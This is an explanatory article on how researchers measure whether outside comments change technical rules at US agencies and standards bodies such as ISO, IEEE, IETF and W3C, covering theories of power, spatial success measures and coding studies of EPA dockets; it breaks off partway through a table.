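# Measuring whether outside stakeholders change the outcome of technical rule-making

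## How technical rules are made and where outsiders take part

Technical rule-making is the writing of detailed rules by an agency, a standards body or a company, outside a legislature. These rules determine, for example, how much soot is allowed in the air, how wireless devices share a channel, or how a web browser handles a login. Most of these bodies invite comments from outside stakeholders, meaning people or groups who are affected by a rule but neither write it nor control the final decision. Political scientists, lawyers and standardisation researchers have tried for decades to find out whether those comments change the rules.

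It can be hard to tell whether a public comment changed a rule, even when the commenter got what it asked for. In January 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed lowering its annual limit on fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 9 and 10. Suppose a patients' group wrote in asking for 9. The final rule, issued in February 2024, set the limit at 9. The group could look for evidence of its influence in the EPA's published responses. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how these are prepared. Agency staff or contractors split long comments into parts, match each part to a section of the rule and bundle it with similar arguments from other people. The agency then answers each bundle without naming commenters, though it often lists their code numbers. The group could therefore find its code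 under a heading and read the shared reply, but still not know whether the EPA chose 9 because of its comment, because of someone else's, or because staff already favoured 9 before the proposal.

Researchers define a group's influence as the difference between the rule an agency adopted and the rule it would have adopted without that group's input. Nobody can observe the second rule, but people can examine the written record, and how much of it exists depends on the rule-making procedure.

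### Notice and comment in the United States

Federal agencies make most of their rules by notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and then issues a final rule. Before the EPA proposes a rule, according to Gehrke and Paz, an internal working group spends two to three years on most major rules, consults interest groups and must get clearance from the White House budget office. Once the proposal is published, anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 90 days. The agency keeps a public online file for each rule, called a docket, with the proposal, the supporting analyses, the comments and any hearing transcripts. If officials meet an outsider during the comment period, they must add at least a summary of the meeting to the docket.

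The agency alone decides, but courts have read the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the procedure, as requiring it to respond to every "significant" comment. The term has no authoritative definition, but the EPA has largely treated a comment as significant if it stays on topic and brings new data or a specific, reasoned argument. A court may strike down all or part of a rule if a litigant proves that the agency did not properly consider a comment. Companies and large environmental groups therefore write long comments partly to prepare for a lawsuit, and the EPA's lawyers search the comments for signs that one is coming.

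The record is hard to interpret because a long and careful reply may mean that a comment persuaded the staff, or only that the agency's lawyers expected the commenter to sue. Gehrke and Paz have the impression that many rules change in technical or legal detail after the comments come in and that very few change in their basic approach, but they give no figures. The docket can also be incomplete, because every comment enters the official record but the agency chooses which ones to post and when.

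### ISO

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, one per country. A company or charity that wants to influence a standard normally goes to its national body, which settles a national position in a "mirror committee" and nominates experts to the ISO group drafting the standard. How well this works for weaker interests depends on who takes part in the national committee. *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report led by the environmental coalition ECOS, cites ISO data in which consumer interests make up less than 1% of recorded stakeholders in technical bodies.

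International associations can also take part as liaison organisations. Under the joint directives that now bind both ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026), category A liaisons contribute to a whole committee, category B liaisons are intergovernmental bodies that want to stay informed, and category C liaisons work in a single drafting group. A committee admits liaisons by a two-thirds vote, and ECOS points out that they must apply separately to each committee. Liaisons may comment but not vote.

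A standard passes through a working draft, a committee draft, an enquiry draft and usually a final draft. The committee draft is the main stage for comments. It circulates for eight weeks by default, the committee's secretariat compiles the replies, and the committee must respond to all of them, which is formally a broader duty than the American one. The chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. Sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned counts against consensus but is not a veto. The enquiry draft then goes to every national body for a 12-week vote. According to ISO, national bodies show the text to as wide a range of national stakeholders as possible and base their vote on the comments they collect.

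The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members (P-members) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes sent without technical comments. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and eight other national bodies vote, seven for and one against. The P-members' 70% approval is above two-thirds, but the draft fails because ten of the 38 votes (26%) are negative. If the one dissenter among the other eight had sent no technical comments, its vote would not count, nine of 37 votes (24%) would be negative, and the draft would pass.

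Technical changes are still possible after the enquiry vote, but not once the final draft goes out for a six-week vote under the same thresholds. A comment submitted with a negative vote at that stage can help defeat the draft but cannot amend it. If the draft passes, ISO keeps the comment for the next revision. Committee members receive the compiled comments, and national bodies receive the report on the enquiry vote, which includes each comment and the secretariat's observation on it. The public gets the finished standard, usually for a fee.

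### IEEE

IEEE is an engineers' association whose standards arm, IEEE SA, wrote the Wi-Fi standards, among others. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a working group writes the draft in meetings open to all interested parties, and a separate balloting group then votes on it. The balloting group consists of individuals or organisations, depending on the project. Any interested or affected party may join it by paying the fee for voting rights and answering the invitation, which stays open for at least 15 days. Members classify themselves in categories such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group.

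At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and 75% of those who vote yes, or vote no with written reasons, must approve. In a group of 100, a draft with 54 yes votes, 18 no votes with reasons and 8 abstentions just passes, because 54 is exactly 75% of the 72 votes counted. As at ISO, a no vote without reasons does not count against the draft. Researchers can therefore read the reasons for every objection that counted.

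A comment resolution group, drawn from the working group, marks each proposed change as accepted, revised or rejected, and must explain its decision on any change it does not accept word for word. Unresolved objections go back to the whole balloting group with the objector's name, the comment and the reply, so that other voters can reconsider their votes. The IEEE SA Standards Board makes the final decision.

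People who do not join the ballot can still comment during a 60-day public review, which starts when the first ballot opens. They may buy the draft, and the resolution group has to answer their comments, but they have no vote. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, each commenter is still a "participant", so a raw count of participants combines people with very different amounts of power. The public record includes little of the substance of the discussion. IEEE (2019) required each published standard to list the members of the working group and the balloting group, but the comments and replies are kept in the balloting system and circulate among the voters.

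### The IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry internet traffic. It has no membership and takes no formal votes. Its working groups do much of their business on open mailing lists, where anyone may post, and each group's chair decides whether it has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the group must address every issue raised but need not accommodate them all. At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of the room without a count.

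Head counts can therefore mislead badly. Resnick argues that a group with a hundred people for a proposal and five against might still lack rough consensus, for example if the five have found a technical problem that nobody has answered. A group with five for and a hundred against could have rough consensus if the hundred raise nothing that it has not already dealt with. He also complained that IETF practice was drifting towards something indistinguishable from voting, so what groups do may differ from the principle.

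The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) gives final approval after a last call for comments. This process leaves a public record, as Resnick's own document shows. Version 02 of the draft, Resnick (2013), dates from March 2013. The IESG's *Last Call* (2013) invited comments on version 05 by 4 November, and its *Document Action* (2014) announced the approval of version 07 the following April. Anyone can still compare versions 05 and 07 and read what people posted in between. The record has one small gap, because the last call allowed commenters, "exceptionally", to write to the steering group directly instead of to the open list.

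### The W3C

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. Its members are dues-paying organisations, whose representatives sit in working groups with W3C staff (the Team) and invited experts. W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) contains the full November 2023 text of its process rules. A newer version took effect on 18 August 2025. Its major changes include an earlier final review by the members and a more formal way of handling issues with the charters of new groups (W3C, 2025).

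Non-members can comment on any published draft, typically through a public issue tracker. When the W3C revised its process rules, its *Call for wide review* (2025) directed specific comments to a GitHub repository and general ones to a public mailing list. Chairs must make sure that a group considers all legitimate objections, including those from the general public. The group should also answer substantive comments on a draft "formally", with a public response that gives reasons, and should keep a record of interesting proposals it did not adopt. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which the W3C defines as substantial support with no sustained objection, and may record a decision despite dissent. Groups vote only as a last resort, with one vote per organisation.

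Any individual, member or not, may file a Formal Objection to a decision. The Team tries to mediate and, if that fails, must start forming a W3C Council from the consortium's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group within 90 days of the filing. The Council upholds or overrules the objection and publishes a report giving its reasons. W3C keeps a public index of the outcomes, including an objection the Council upheld about declaring the Vibration API, a browser feature, obsolete. But the deliberations are confidential, and the report may not attribute a position to any Council member. Member organisations also review each standard before it becomes final. Their comments go to channels that only members or the Team can read, unless the reviewer chooses to publish them.

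### What each procedure leaves behind

| Procedure | Who may comment | Who decides | What the public can read | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US notice and comment | Anyone | The agency | Proposed and final rule, most comments, the agency's responses | Most of the work before the proposal; comments the agency does not post |
| ISO | National bodies and liaison organisations; others through their national body | National bodies, by ballot | The published standard | Drafts' comment logs and voting reports |
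| IEEE | Working group, balloters, public reviewers | Balloting group, then the Standards Board | Names of the working group and balloters | Most comments and the replies to them |
| IETF | Anyone | Chairs, then the steering group | List archives, every draft version, approval notices | Private messages and conversations |
| W3C | Anyone | Working group, members, Council on objections | Drafts, issue trackers, Council reports | Member-only reviews, Council deliberations |

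Researchers mostly choose a method to suit the records available. A docket holds both the requests and the text before and after them, so people can check by hand whether each request appears in the final rule, or use software to compare thousands of comments with the rule. The IETF's archives allow a similar comparison of emails with successive drafts, and their dates help show what came first. The W3C's objections suit close study of individual disputes. At ISO the best evidence is the comment log, a committee's list of comments with the decision on each, but a researcher usually needs a seat on the committee, or a contact who has one, to get it. Researchers without that access can conduct interviews, which yield people's opinions about who was influential.

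Results from the American docket do not automatically apply to ISO, because the two differ in who may speak, how decisions are made, and what researchers could measure. Even the American docket is most complete from the proposal onwards, so a comparison of the proposed and final rules may miss the influence of a group that won its point during the two or three years of drafting.

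## What counts as influence and what counts as token consultation

It is hard to know what an agency would have done without a group's input. Political scientists faced a more general form of this problem in the 1950s, when they tried to define power.

In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) holds that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. If a man on an American street corner "commands" every driver to keep to the right, they all will, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power when he makes traffic turn at a junction where most cars normally go straight ahead.

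Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably and measured them as the difference between two probabilities. If a president's television appeal raises the chance that the Senate will vote for a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, the president's power over that vote, by that means, is 0.3. If the appeal makes no difference, it is zero. It can also be negative, as with a son who would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. A comment on a draft rule could backfire in the same way.

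Dahl added two conditions that researchers can often check. The attempt to influence must come before the response, and the two people must have some connection. A comment cannot have influenced an agency if it arrived after the agency had settled the point or if nobody there read it. Dates can also change who appears to have influence. Dahl imagined a company whose top officials always carry out the president's new policies. The president looks powerful until someone discovers that the head of sales proposed each policy first.

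The probabilities of an outcome with and without outside comments are much harder to establish, because an agency writes each rule only once. Comparing averages across many rules helps only if the rules that attracted comments were otherwise like those that did not. In *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, researchers at Animal Ask, which studies campaigns for animals, found only one study that identified the counterfactual effect of lobbying, and it covered a single policy issue. They advised against using published estimates to model what lobbying achieves.

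### Power to keep a matter off the agenda

Dahl's examples all involve a visible attempt to change what someone does. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that such examples leave out "nondecision-making", in which people use a community's values, institutions and procedures to confine decisions to "safe" issues. An agency might leave a requirement out of its proposal because it expects a powerful industry to fight it. The docket would then contain no comment on the requirement and no sign that anyone had blocked it.

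Bachrach and Baratz had already reinterpreted one of Dahl's cases in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Dahl had found that a citizens' commission in New Haven, Connecticut, never initiated a proposal or vetoed one of the mayor's, and took this as evidence that it had almost no power. They replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would have opposed. A perfect record of success can also mislead. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, Congress will pass them all, but that does not give the president power over Congress.

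Unvoiced demands are a serious problem for anyone who relies on comments, but they are hard to study. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized Bachrach and Baratz for confusing covert control with the general bias of a political system, and for an approach that did not help empirical research. Some researchers have since studied the agenda directly. *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, published in The Loop, used 185 interviews and 818 media articles to examine 56 European Union policy issues, partly by checking whether the agenda matched what each group wanted, and found that citizen groups did better than business. Still, interviews and press coverage are unlikely to reveal a demand that nobody ever voiced.

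### Process tracing, attributed influence and preference attainment

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) sorts the existing research into three approaches, which use different evidence and tend to err in different ways.

Process tracing reconstructs one decision step by step. The researcher finds out what a group wanted, whom it approached, how officials responded and how far the result matched its wishes, and tests other explanations of the result. The main weakness is that some of the evidence is usually missing. If a group lobbied in private, the researcher may find a gap in the evidence and conclude that the group had no influence, so the method tends to underestimate influence.

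It also lacks a clear standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and wanted the matter handled internationally. The forum achieved both aims, but the researcher who studied the case judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential. By Dahl's standard, that depends on whether the group would have achieved them anyway.

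Attributed influence is how influential a group is said to be by itself, its rivals or expert observers. A survey is relatively easy to run and can cover every channel of influence, including private meetings. But it measures what people believe, and many have reasons to distort their answers. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that, on European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has far more influence than they do, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse.

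Preference attainment is how close the final rule comes to what a group asked for, whatever the cause. Researchers can measure it across many decisions at once, and because it depends only on the result, it can reflect the effects of secret lobbying. But it also counts outcomes that would have happened anyway, so it tends to overestimate influence. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, point out that groups in a negotiation often ask for more than they want, so a group that seems to have got half of its demands may be entirely satisfied. Vannoni (2016), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, complained that the approach had come to dominate the field with little discussion of what it does and does not measure.

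Process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so Dür suggests using them together. Researchers who compare several measures, as a Swiss team did with three, then have to decide what to do when the results disagree. Dür raises that question but does not answer it.

### Success and influence on a scale

The difference between getting what you want and causing it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an agency proposes that companies must report product faults within 60 days, and the final rule says 50. A consumer group had asked for 30. Its success is the distance between its ideal and the draft, minus the distance between its ideal and the final rule:

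success = |ideal − draft| − |ideal − final|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap matters, not its direction. The group was 30 days from the draft and is 20 days from the final rule, so its success is 10. To get its influence, replace the draft with the counterfactual:

influence = |ideal − counterfactual| − |ideal − final|

Suppose that without the consumer group's comment the agency would have chosen 55 days, perhaps because its own staff already thought 60 was too long. The group would then have been 25 days from its ideal instead of 20, so its influence is 5 days. The other half of its success would have happened without the comment.

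Suppose a doctors' association wanted 50 days but never commented. The draft was 10 days away from that and the final rule matched it exactly, so the association's success is also 10. Its influence is zero because it sent no input, so the rule without its input is the rule the agency adopted. The consumer group's counterfactual of 55 doesn't apply here, because each group has its own.

Finally, a trade association asked for 70 days. The rule moved away from that, from 60 to 50, so the association's success is −10. But suppose the agency would have gone down to 40 without the association's objections. The association would then have been 30 days from its ideal instead of 20, so its influence is 10, the highest of the three.

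| Group | Wanted | Success from the draft (60 days) | Rule without its input | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer group | 30 days | 10 | 55 days | 5 |
| Doctors' association (silent) | 50 days | 10 | 50 days | 0 |
| Trade association | 70 days | −10 | 40 days | 10 |

Political scientists call what the trade association did counteractive lobbying, and it is a common reason why a group's influence can look smaller than it is. Egerod and Junk have used statistical models to estimate, in three settings, how much one lobbyist's success depends on its opponents' activity. If the documents are good enough, a researcher can fill in the columns for what each group wanted and for its success, but the last two columns must always be inferred.

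### How the starting point changes the result

Even the success scores depend on where the measurement starts. Suppose the old rule in the example allowed 100 days. Measured from that rule, the trade association started 30 days from its ideal and ended 20 days away, so its success score is 10 instead of −10. Measuring from the draft isolates what happened during the comment period, while measuring from the old rule covers the whole process, including anything that groups achieved before a draft existed.

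For *Interest group success in the European Union* (2015), Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall interviewed European Commission officials about 70 proposed EU laws, which raise the same measurement problem as agency rules. On each disputed issue, the officials placed every prominent group's position, the final outcome and the "reversion point" (what would apply if no new law passed) on a scale from 0 to 100. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers wanted no tightening of the existing targets (0) and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres (100). The official put the outcome about three-quarters of the way towards the environmental groups' position. The researchers could check 251 of these positions against what groups had written to the Commission, and the two agreed closely.

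Business groups typically held positions closer to the final laws than citizen groups did, so a simple measure of distance would have made business groups look more successful. Measured from the reversion point, which is what would apply without a new law, the average success score was −1.82 for business and 25.16 for citizen groups. Much of this difference arose because business groups wanted exactly the reversion point on 36% of the occasions when they took a position, so any change counted as a loss.

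Dür and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about success rather than influence. They argue that if luck were all that mattered, success would not vary systematically with the type of group. That makes pure chance unlikely, but it does not rule out that some groups succeeded because they shared the Commission's aims. Part of their explanation is that the Commission benefits from producing new laws and citizen groups often want more regulation, so some of these groups might have succeeded without lobbying.

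*Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several versions of the measure. Including a reversion point affected the findings, but the way it was included mostly did not. The notable exception was that calculating a group's improvement as a fraction instead of a difference gave results with a correlation of only 0.54 between the two versions. Readers should therefore check both the reversion point and the formula before comparing one study's winners with another's.

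### Groups that get what they want without asking

In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss a proposal to treat luck as separate from power, because luck lets some people get what they want without trying. The doctors' association in the example was lucky in this sense. If such luck were spread evenly, it would add noise to a study without favouring any sort of group.

The evidence suggests that influence is not spread evenly. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey that asked interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic how far policies matched their groups' goals. The researchers compared groups that lobbied a lot with groups that lobbied little or not at all. Larger organisations reported more success even when they lobbied little. On Covid-19 policies, so did business groups and economically more important sectors. The researchers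 call this structural power, meaning that decisions automatically favour some economically important interests.

The survey recorded what leaders thought they had achieved, so it cannot by itself show why. Officials may have expected trouble if they ignored a large employer, or they may have had their own reasons for wanting the same policy. The quiet groups may also have benefited from other people's lobbying. Junk and Hanegraaff's *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders* describes this as a widely accepted theory that nobody had tested empirically.

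These explanations call for different counterfactuals. If officials soften a rule because they fear a silent company's reaction, the company gave no input that could have influenced them, but the rule would have been stricter if the company had not existed. Dür makes a similar point about EU farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates the farm lobby's reaction before proposing reforms. A study of comments can at best estimate the effect of commenting. It misses the advantage of groups that do not need to comment, and if it includes only groups that commented, it also leaves out the silent groups' wins.

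### Token consultation

Whether a particular group had influence is a separate question from whether the agency's request for input was genuine. The best-known answer to the second question is the ranking of kinds of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which draws on American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. Its eight rungs, from lowest to highest, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein classed informing, consultation and placation as tokenism because people on those rungs can speak but have no assurance that those in charge will act on what they hear.

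American notice and comment ranks no higher than consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the agency alone decides. It would rank no higher even if comments changed every rule, because Arnstein ranked participation by how much power people have, not by whether their input made a difference. Two cases in the article illustrate this distinction.

Arnstein puts two cases on the consultation rung. In New Haven, officials called a large meeting about a grant proposal that they had written without the residents. The director said it was only a request for planning money and that residents would be deeply involved later. He then took a show of hands on each part of the plan, asking, for example, who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged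 them. The residents explained that the same shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and create new credit institutions instead.

Under a stricter test, a consultation is token if no input could have changed the decision, however many people took part. In Dahl's terms, the difference between the two probabilities has to be zero for every comment that someone might have sent, not only for those that arrived. In Dahl's example, a polite suggestion that a student called Jones read a certain book over the holidays leaves the chance that he will do so at one in a hundred, but a threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred. Someone who saw only the polite suggestion might wrongly conclude that nothing would work. Likewise, an agency that rejects a weak comment might have accepted a better one.

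Consultation can also be token on some parts of a rule and not on others. An agency may have settled its basic approach before asking for comments but left the deadlines open. That would fit Gehrke and Paz's impression that comments often change technical details but very rarely the approach. So it makes sense to apply the test to each question the agency asked.

### Three reasons why nothing changes

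When a consultation leaves the draft unchanged, the success formula cannot show whether it was token, though critics often treat the lack of change as proof. If the final rule in the earlier example had stayed at 60 days, every group would have scored zero, including those that wanted 60 all along. An unchanged draft has at least three possible explanations, and they need different evidence.

**The input agreed with the draft.** A researcher can check this by reading the comments. Comments that support a draft can still have an effect by keeping the agency from changing it. If the draft said 60 days and the agency would have moved to 55 without its supporters, a supporter that wanted 60 had an influence of 5 days, even though the final rule matched the draft.

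**The agency considered the input and rejected it for stated reasons.** Evidence of this would be a reply that addresses the actual argument and, ideally, indicates what would have persuaded the agency. But the stated reasons may not justify the rejection. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Officials proposed four for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation about land costs, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that a fairer distribution was possible with the same money.

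Consultation is token if the decision was already fixed before the comments came in. An agency's reply to comments is unlikely to admit this, and even a thorough reply may have been written only to protect the agency in a lawsuit. Better evidence is an earlier commitment to a particular outcome, such as a signed contract, a public promise or a statute that dictates the answer. A statute like this does not necessarily mean the agency acted in bad faith, but asking the public about a point the law has already settled is still token consultation. Where no such commitment turns up, dated internal drafts and emails may show whether staff were still discussing alternatives when the comments arrived.

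## Checking by hand whether requests reached the final rule

Researchers can read each comment in an American rule-making docket, list the changes its author requested and look for them in the final rule. This method measures preference attainment, so it can show who got what they wanted but not why.

### How the coding works

In the invented rule on product faults, the agency proposed a 60-day reporting limit and settled on 50. A coder reads the consumer group's letter, which may be 20 pages long, and reduces it to three requests: a 30-day limit, a clearer definition of "fault" and a standard reporting form. The coder then finds the matching passages in the proposed and final rules and records what happened to each request. If the agency clarified the definition and added the form, the group got two requests in full and a third of the reduction it wanted in the reporting limit (10 days out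 of 30).

Some researchers rely on the preamble to the final rule, where the agency summarises the comments issue by issue and answers them. Recording these answers is quicker than comparing the proposed and final rules, but the coder has to trust the agency's own account of what it changed and why.

The choice of which rules to study affects the result. Shapiro (2013), in *When Will They Listen*, left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them was too much work, though he acknowledged that they were arguably among the most prominent. He also sampled only rules that agencies had finished. If a group asks an agency to abandon a proposal and the agency does so, there is no final rule to compare, so the group's complete success is missing from the data.

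Two people reading the same letter may list different requests, so researchers check coder agreement, which is how often coders working independently reach the same answer. Shapiro had two research assistants code the same rule on electronic prescriptions. Their results differed enough that he decided his instructions were too vague. He rewrote the instructions and had the assistants code another rule, and they agreed about 90% of the time.

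A figure like 90% can flatter the coders, because people who guess will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark nine requests in ten as refused. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a mediocre kappa of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each had marked only half the requests as refused, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

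The last step is a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one quantity changes with another while holding other measured factors constant. Suppose a researcher scores each rule from −1 (the final version is looser than the draft) to 1 (it is stricter) and scores the average request on the same scale. If the coefficient is 0.5, rules on which every commenter wanted stricter regulation moved, on average, half a point further toward strictness than rules on which the requests cancelled out. The researcher can then add other factors, such as how many of the commenters were businesses.

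### Business comments on less prominent rules

Shapiro considered Susan Webb Yackee's studies perhaps the most sophisticated in the field. In *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (2006), Yackee studied 40 rules from four agencies and concluded that interest groups' comments can change final rules and often do. A companion article, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), used 40 rules and 1,444 interest group comments and found that groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

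In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence as their share of the commenters rose. That second result is harder to dismiss as coincidence, but businesses might have either pressured officials or given them better information. Shapiro adds that agencies that expect businesses to object might propose stricter rules than they want, so that they can look responsive later.

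Yackee acknowledged that her 40 rules had a low political profile and that the result might not hold for more prominent ones. Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Shapiro cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, in which changes between the draft and the final rule were four times as likely to favour business as other parties. He also cites a study that found little evidence of a business advantage at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists a 2020 study by Brian Libgober among those with systematic evidence that comments influenced rules, in this case at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank. These findings do not contradict each other, because comments can influence an agency's rules without businesses having a special advantage there.

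### Clarifications and changes of substance

Shapiro wanted to know whether agencies responded differently on more prominent rules. He chose 12 "economically significant" rules from seven agencies. The term generally means an economic impact of at least $100 million in a year. The rules received an average of 1,126 comments each. His assistants read the preambles and counted each issue the agency discussed as one observation, however many people had raised it. They found 708 issues, of which 660 were criticisms of the proposed rules.

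The assistants sorted the criticisms by what the commenters wanted, and recorded whether the agency agreed.

| Request | Agency agreed | Agency disagreed | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the text | 81 | 68 | 54% |
| Regulate less strictly | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| Regulate more strictly | 95 | 173 | 35% |

Agencies agreed with more than half of the requests for clarification but with only 38% of the requests for a substantive change. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference in agreement rates between requests for looser rules and requests for stricter ones is not. Agencies changed nothing in about one in eleven of the cases where they agreed, because they thought the draft already dealt with the concern or because a statute prevented the change.

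A clarification can matter a great deal to a company that does not know whether a rule covers it, but it usually requires the agency to give up very little. If most successful requests were about wording, comments could have little effect on policy despite the overall success rate of 42%.

Agencies agreed with only six of 42 legal objections (14%), although Shapiro had expected them to give way to legal arguments to avoid losing in court. When they disagreed with a legal objection, their replies averaged 552 words, compared with 207 for other issues. This supports the suspicion that a long reply often has more to do with a possible lawsuit than with persuasion. However, the 14% may be too low, because legal objections usually attack a whole rule or a large part of it. An agency that accepted one might withdraw the proposal, which would then not appear in a study of final rules.

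The sample of twelve rules is also small. Agencies agreed with commenters on 61% of the issues in the three rules finished under President George W. Bush and on 34% in the nine finished under President Obama. Commenters asked for stricter regulation more often on the Obama-era rules, but Shapiro warned against reading much into a difference that rests on three rules.

Shapiro's 42% is a share of issues, so it is not comparable with percentages in this literature that are based on whole rules. William West's earlier study found significant changes in only 16 of 42 rules, or 38%, and West was unsure whether comments had caused even those. All 12 of Shapiro's rules changed somewhere, so he would have reported 100% if he had counted rules with any change.

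### Form letters at the EPA

In a mass comment campaign, an organisation asks its supporters to send the agency identical or nearly identical letters. *Lost in the flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examines 1,049 of these campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017. Prasad, a co-author, describes an earlier version covering 21 rules in more detail in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*. The letters averaged 223 words. Campaigns produced 10,487 letters on average, but the median was 408, so a few very large campaigns account for much of the total.

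For the earlier version, the team compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves. They coded what each one asked for on five dimensions: who the rule covers, which substances it covers, how strict its targets are, when it takes effect, and what companies must monitor and report. They then coded the changes between the draft and final rule on the same dimensions and checked whether those changes matched the requests.

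The EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' own comments, but it referred to each organisation's comment about 14 times and to each campaign about three times. The organisations' requests were consistent with the actual changes 42% of the time, compared with 26% for the campaigns. In the published study, Balla and colleagues also found that final rules generally did not match commenters' requests, especially those made by campaigns. They concluded that legal requirements matter more to the agency than political pressure, since form letters rarely contain evidence that the EPA would have to answer.

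That explanation is plausible. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe a similar gap, in which individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information while well-funded groups send enormous comments that seem designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. But the difference between 42% and 26% may also reflect what people asked for. Environmental groups sponsored 411 of the campaigns in the earlier version, more than all other kinds of sponsor combined, and campaigns supporting regulation mostly demanded stricter rules. Regulated companies tended to ask for fewer requirements or later deadlines in their own comments. If the EPA finds it easier to postpone a deadline than to tighten a pollution limit, the companies would do better even if the agency ignored the length and quality of comments.

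### The letter or the coalition

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, may send the EPA a long legal analysis and also ask its supporters to send form letters. According to *Policy Influence*, a chapter of the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's 2021 dissertation, *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, the letters are there to help the analysis succeed. The useful comparison is therefore between the Sierra Club's analyses on rules where it ran a campaign and its analyses on rules where it did not. Judge-Lord thinks Balla and colleagues make the wrong comparison, because they would compare how the EPA treated the letters with how it treated comments like the analysis.

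Counting letters or sponsors also exaggerates the amount of evidence. The 1,049 campaigns average nearly 50 per rule, but Judge-Lord says that an EPA rule rarely attracts campaigns from more than two or three coalitions. If 40 allied groups run separate campaigns for the same change and the EPA refuses, a study that counts sponsors records 40 failures for one decision. Judge-Lord therefore used the coalition as his unit of analysis, defining it as the people and organisations that want the same outcome from the same rule, whether or not they coordinate.

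In *Iterative Hand-Coding and Computational Text Analysis*, Judge-Lord (2024) collected over 58 million comments that 60 agencies received between 2005 and 2020 to find coalitions. Campaigns targeted only 816 of 42,426 rulemaking dockets, but those 816 received 99% of all the comments. Just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments. He used software to remove any ten-word phrase copied from the proposed rule and then group comments that shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others, so that a person could read one copy of each form letter instead of all of them.

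People still had to decide which groups belonged in the same coalition. On one rule about internet gambling, coders put several groups into a single coalition because their letters used similar language about dog racing. An automatic check flagged the coalition because one member had got most of what it wanted and the others had not. The agency had granted that member's request to exempt "pari-mutuel wagering", a form of pooled betting, but had refused the others' request to exempt dog racing. The coders moved the successful group into its own coalition.

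For the chapter on influence, Judge-Lord drew a random sample of 31 rules that had attracted a campaign and added 45 that had no campaign but on which the same organisations had commented. Coders read 6,171 documents and grouped them into 256 coalitions, 102 of which were single organisations. They scored each coalition from −2, if the rule moved in the opposite direction from what the coalition wanted, to 2, if the coalition got most of what it asked for. He illustrated the scoring with two EPA rules. One, from 2015, defined which waters federal law protects. The other, proposed in 2008, ended a policy that let companies measure large particles in the air as a stand-in for more harmful fine ones.

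| Rule | Coalition | Organisations | Form letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected waters | Environmental groups, for the rule | 15 | 943,931 | 1 |
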